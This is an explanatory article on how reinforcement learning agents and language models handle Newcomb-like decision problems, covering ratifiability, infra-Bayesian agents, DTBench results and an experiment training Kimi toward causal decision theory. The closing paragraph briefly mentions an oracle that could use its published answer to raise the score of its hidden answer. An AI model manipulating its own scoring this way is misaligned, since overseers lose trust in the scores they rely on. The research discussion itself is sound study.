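In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen report an early experiment in which standard reinforcement learning agents learned the action with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. If an accurate predictor forecasts each individual choice, one-boxing pays more on average, so an agent that compares average rewards will learn to take one box.

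The result changes if the predictor forecasts the agent's policy instead. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, think this is more realistic for AI systems, because someone who knows a program's code can work out the probabilities of its choices even if it chooses at random. They study environments where rewards depend directly on both the policy and the action taken.

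One of their examples is a self-driving car. If a car drove carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, other drivers would treat it the same on both kinds of day, and the data might favour careful driving. But once people know a type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it more often, which makes its journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing therefore earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. Two-boxing earns 5 more at every value of p, so a learner that compares actions moves towards it. But the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5p on average, so the learner's average reward falls from 10 to 5 as it moves from always one-boxing to always two-boxing.

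The general result uses the philosophical concept of ratifiability. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues consider agents that estimate the value of each action, as Q-learning does. If the estimates become accurate and the agent eventually almost always picks the action with the highest estimate, any policy it converges to is ratifiable. In their Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

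If the agent settled on a policy that sometimes took a worse action, its estimates would eventually reflect this and it would change its policy. This proof requires the agent to keep trying every action. An agent that stops exploring could settle on one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing pays more under its current policy.

Some of these agents never converge on a policy. In Death in Damascus, where Death predicts which of two cities you will visit, the best policy is to choose each city half the time, and this policy is also ratifiable. But a common kind of learner, which takes the action with the highest estimated value except when it occasionally explores at random, never chooses evenly and so can't converge. A "softmax" learner chooses actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated values. In a version of the problem where the best policy is to visit one city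 two thirds of the time, softmax learners reliably found that policy if their randomness decreased slowly enough.

Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which even softmax learners almost surely fail to converge. In another test, a learner played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent whose probabilities of playing each move matched the learner's own. A win scored 1 and a loss scored −10. Learners kept switching moves, but stayed with each move for longer and longer periods. The researchers suspect that the frequencies of the moves never settle either, but they haven't proved it.

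### Comparing whole policies

A learner that estimated the value of policies instead of actions could avoid the Newcomb result. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares policies this way. An infra-Bayesian agent can treat several hypotheses as possible without assigning them probabilities. It chooses the policy with the best expected reward under the least favourable hypothesis.

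In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the expected reward is

10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p).

Raising p from 0 to 1 changes this by 20α − 11, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. On average over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above this threshold and both boxes below it. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that the agent can represent a predictor of its policy and calculate the best response, but not that it could discover such a predictor.

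Another of their experiments did involve learning, but no predictor. The agent repeatedly chose between two arms, one of which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm could also lose the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with the probability shown. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

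| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong beliefs. It did no better than a Bayesian agent with correct beliefs, and considerably worse when most worlds were safe. Aryal and colleagues have so far tested the approach only on small problems without sequences of states.

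### What language models say

Language models learn from text that includes the debate over Newcomb's problem, so they can express a view on it without any training on such problems. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a dataset for measuring these views. They found that models with better decision-theoretic reasoning and higher general capability were more likely to take one box, according to the forum post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*.

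The dataset, now called DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, 407 have objectively correct answers and measure reasoning ability, while the other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Anthropic says the ability questions cover situations where a model's behaviour is accurately predicted or where it interacts with near copies of itself. A model can score highly on the ability questions without favouring either EDT or CDT.

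Later tests mostly point the same way. In an informal test from June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, every model's answer favored one-boxing. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, tested 15 models on 64 systematically varied problems. On average, 84% of a model's responses supported EDT.

The forum post on "smoking thirders" tested models from early 2026 and added the smoking lesion problem. The models took one box in Newcomb's problem but also chose to smoke, which fits FDT better than a simple version of EDT. This evidence isn't conclusive, since some evidentialists also defend smoking, and a model could give the most popular answer to each famous problem without applying any theory consistently.

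Some models also favour FDT when asked directly which decision theory they prefer. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 post, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 samples.

### What language models do

A model's stated theory may not explain its choices, as the write-up of the June 2025 test points out. It also mentions pilot results in which models cooperated with a twin less often than they took one box, although the two problems have a similar structure.

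*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analyses more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game scenarios. Models cooperated with copies of themselves because they inferred that the copies would behave similarly, and they cooperated just as much with a stranger whose behaviour was equally correlated with theirs. A CDT agent would ignore this correlation in a one-off game. The models differed considerably, and telling them to be "rational" moved some model families in opposite directions.

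The Kimi experiment tested whether training on choices also changes stated views. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. For each prompt, the model produced 16 responses, each graded by its average payoff against the other 15. Training reinforced the responses graded above the group's average.

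Suppose eight responses cooperate and eight defect. A cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, so its grade is (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. A defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, so its grade is 16/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection at every step, even though the average payoff falls towards 0 as defection spreads. As in Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem, the method compares actions while holding fixed the policy that produces the other responses.

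After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, the model answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, compared with none before training.

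Defection was the expected result of this training method. The change in Kimi's abstract views is more surprising, and it suggests that models' statements and behavior are not entirely separate. The researchers chose an artificial setting that would show the effect cheaply, and they have no estimate of its size in ordinary training. They also think developers might easily override the effect by training for the views they want.

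A commenter objected that FDT would probably recommend defecting here too, because a response could gain only at the expense of others in its group. On that view, Kimi learned the right choice for the way it was graded and came to associate that choice with CDT. The prompts described the payoffs but not how training would use them.

The experiment also raises the question of why leading models still favour FDT if reinforcement learning pushes towards CDT. In the discussion under the post, a contributor to DTBench suggested that AI companies haven't yet done much of the relevant multi-agent training. Another reader said that models' stated views might not match their behaviour.

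Companies may also reward teams of agents for their combined results, which would reinforce cooperation between copies. That could make the agents more useful, but it might also push them away from CDT. In the example with two questions about the firm, CDT was the only theory that kept the oracle from using its published answer to raise the score of its hidden answer.
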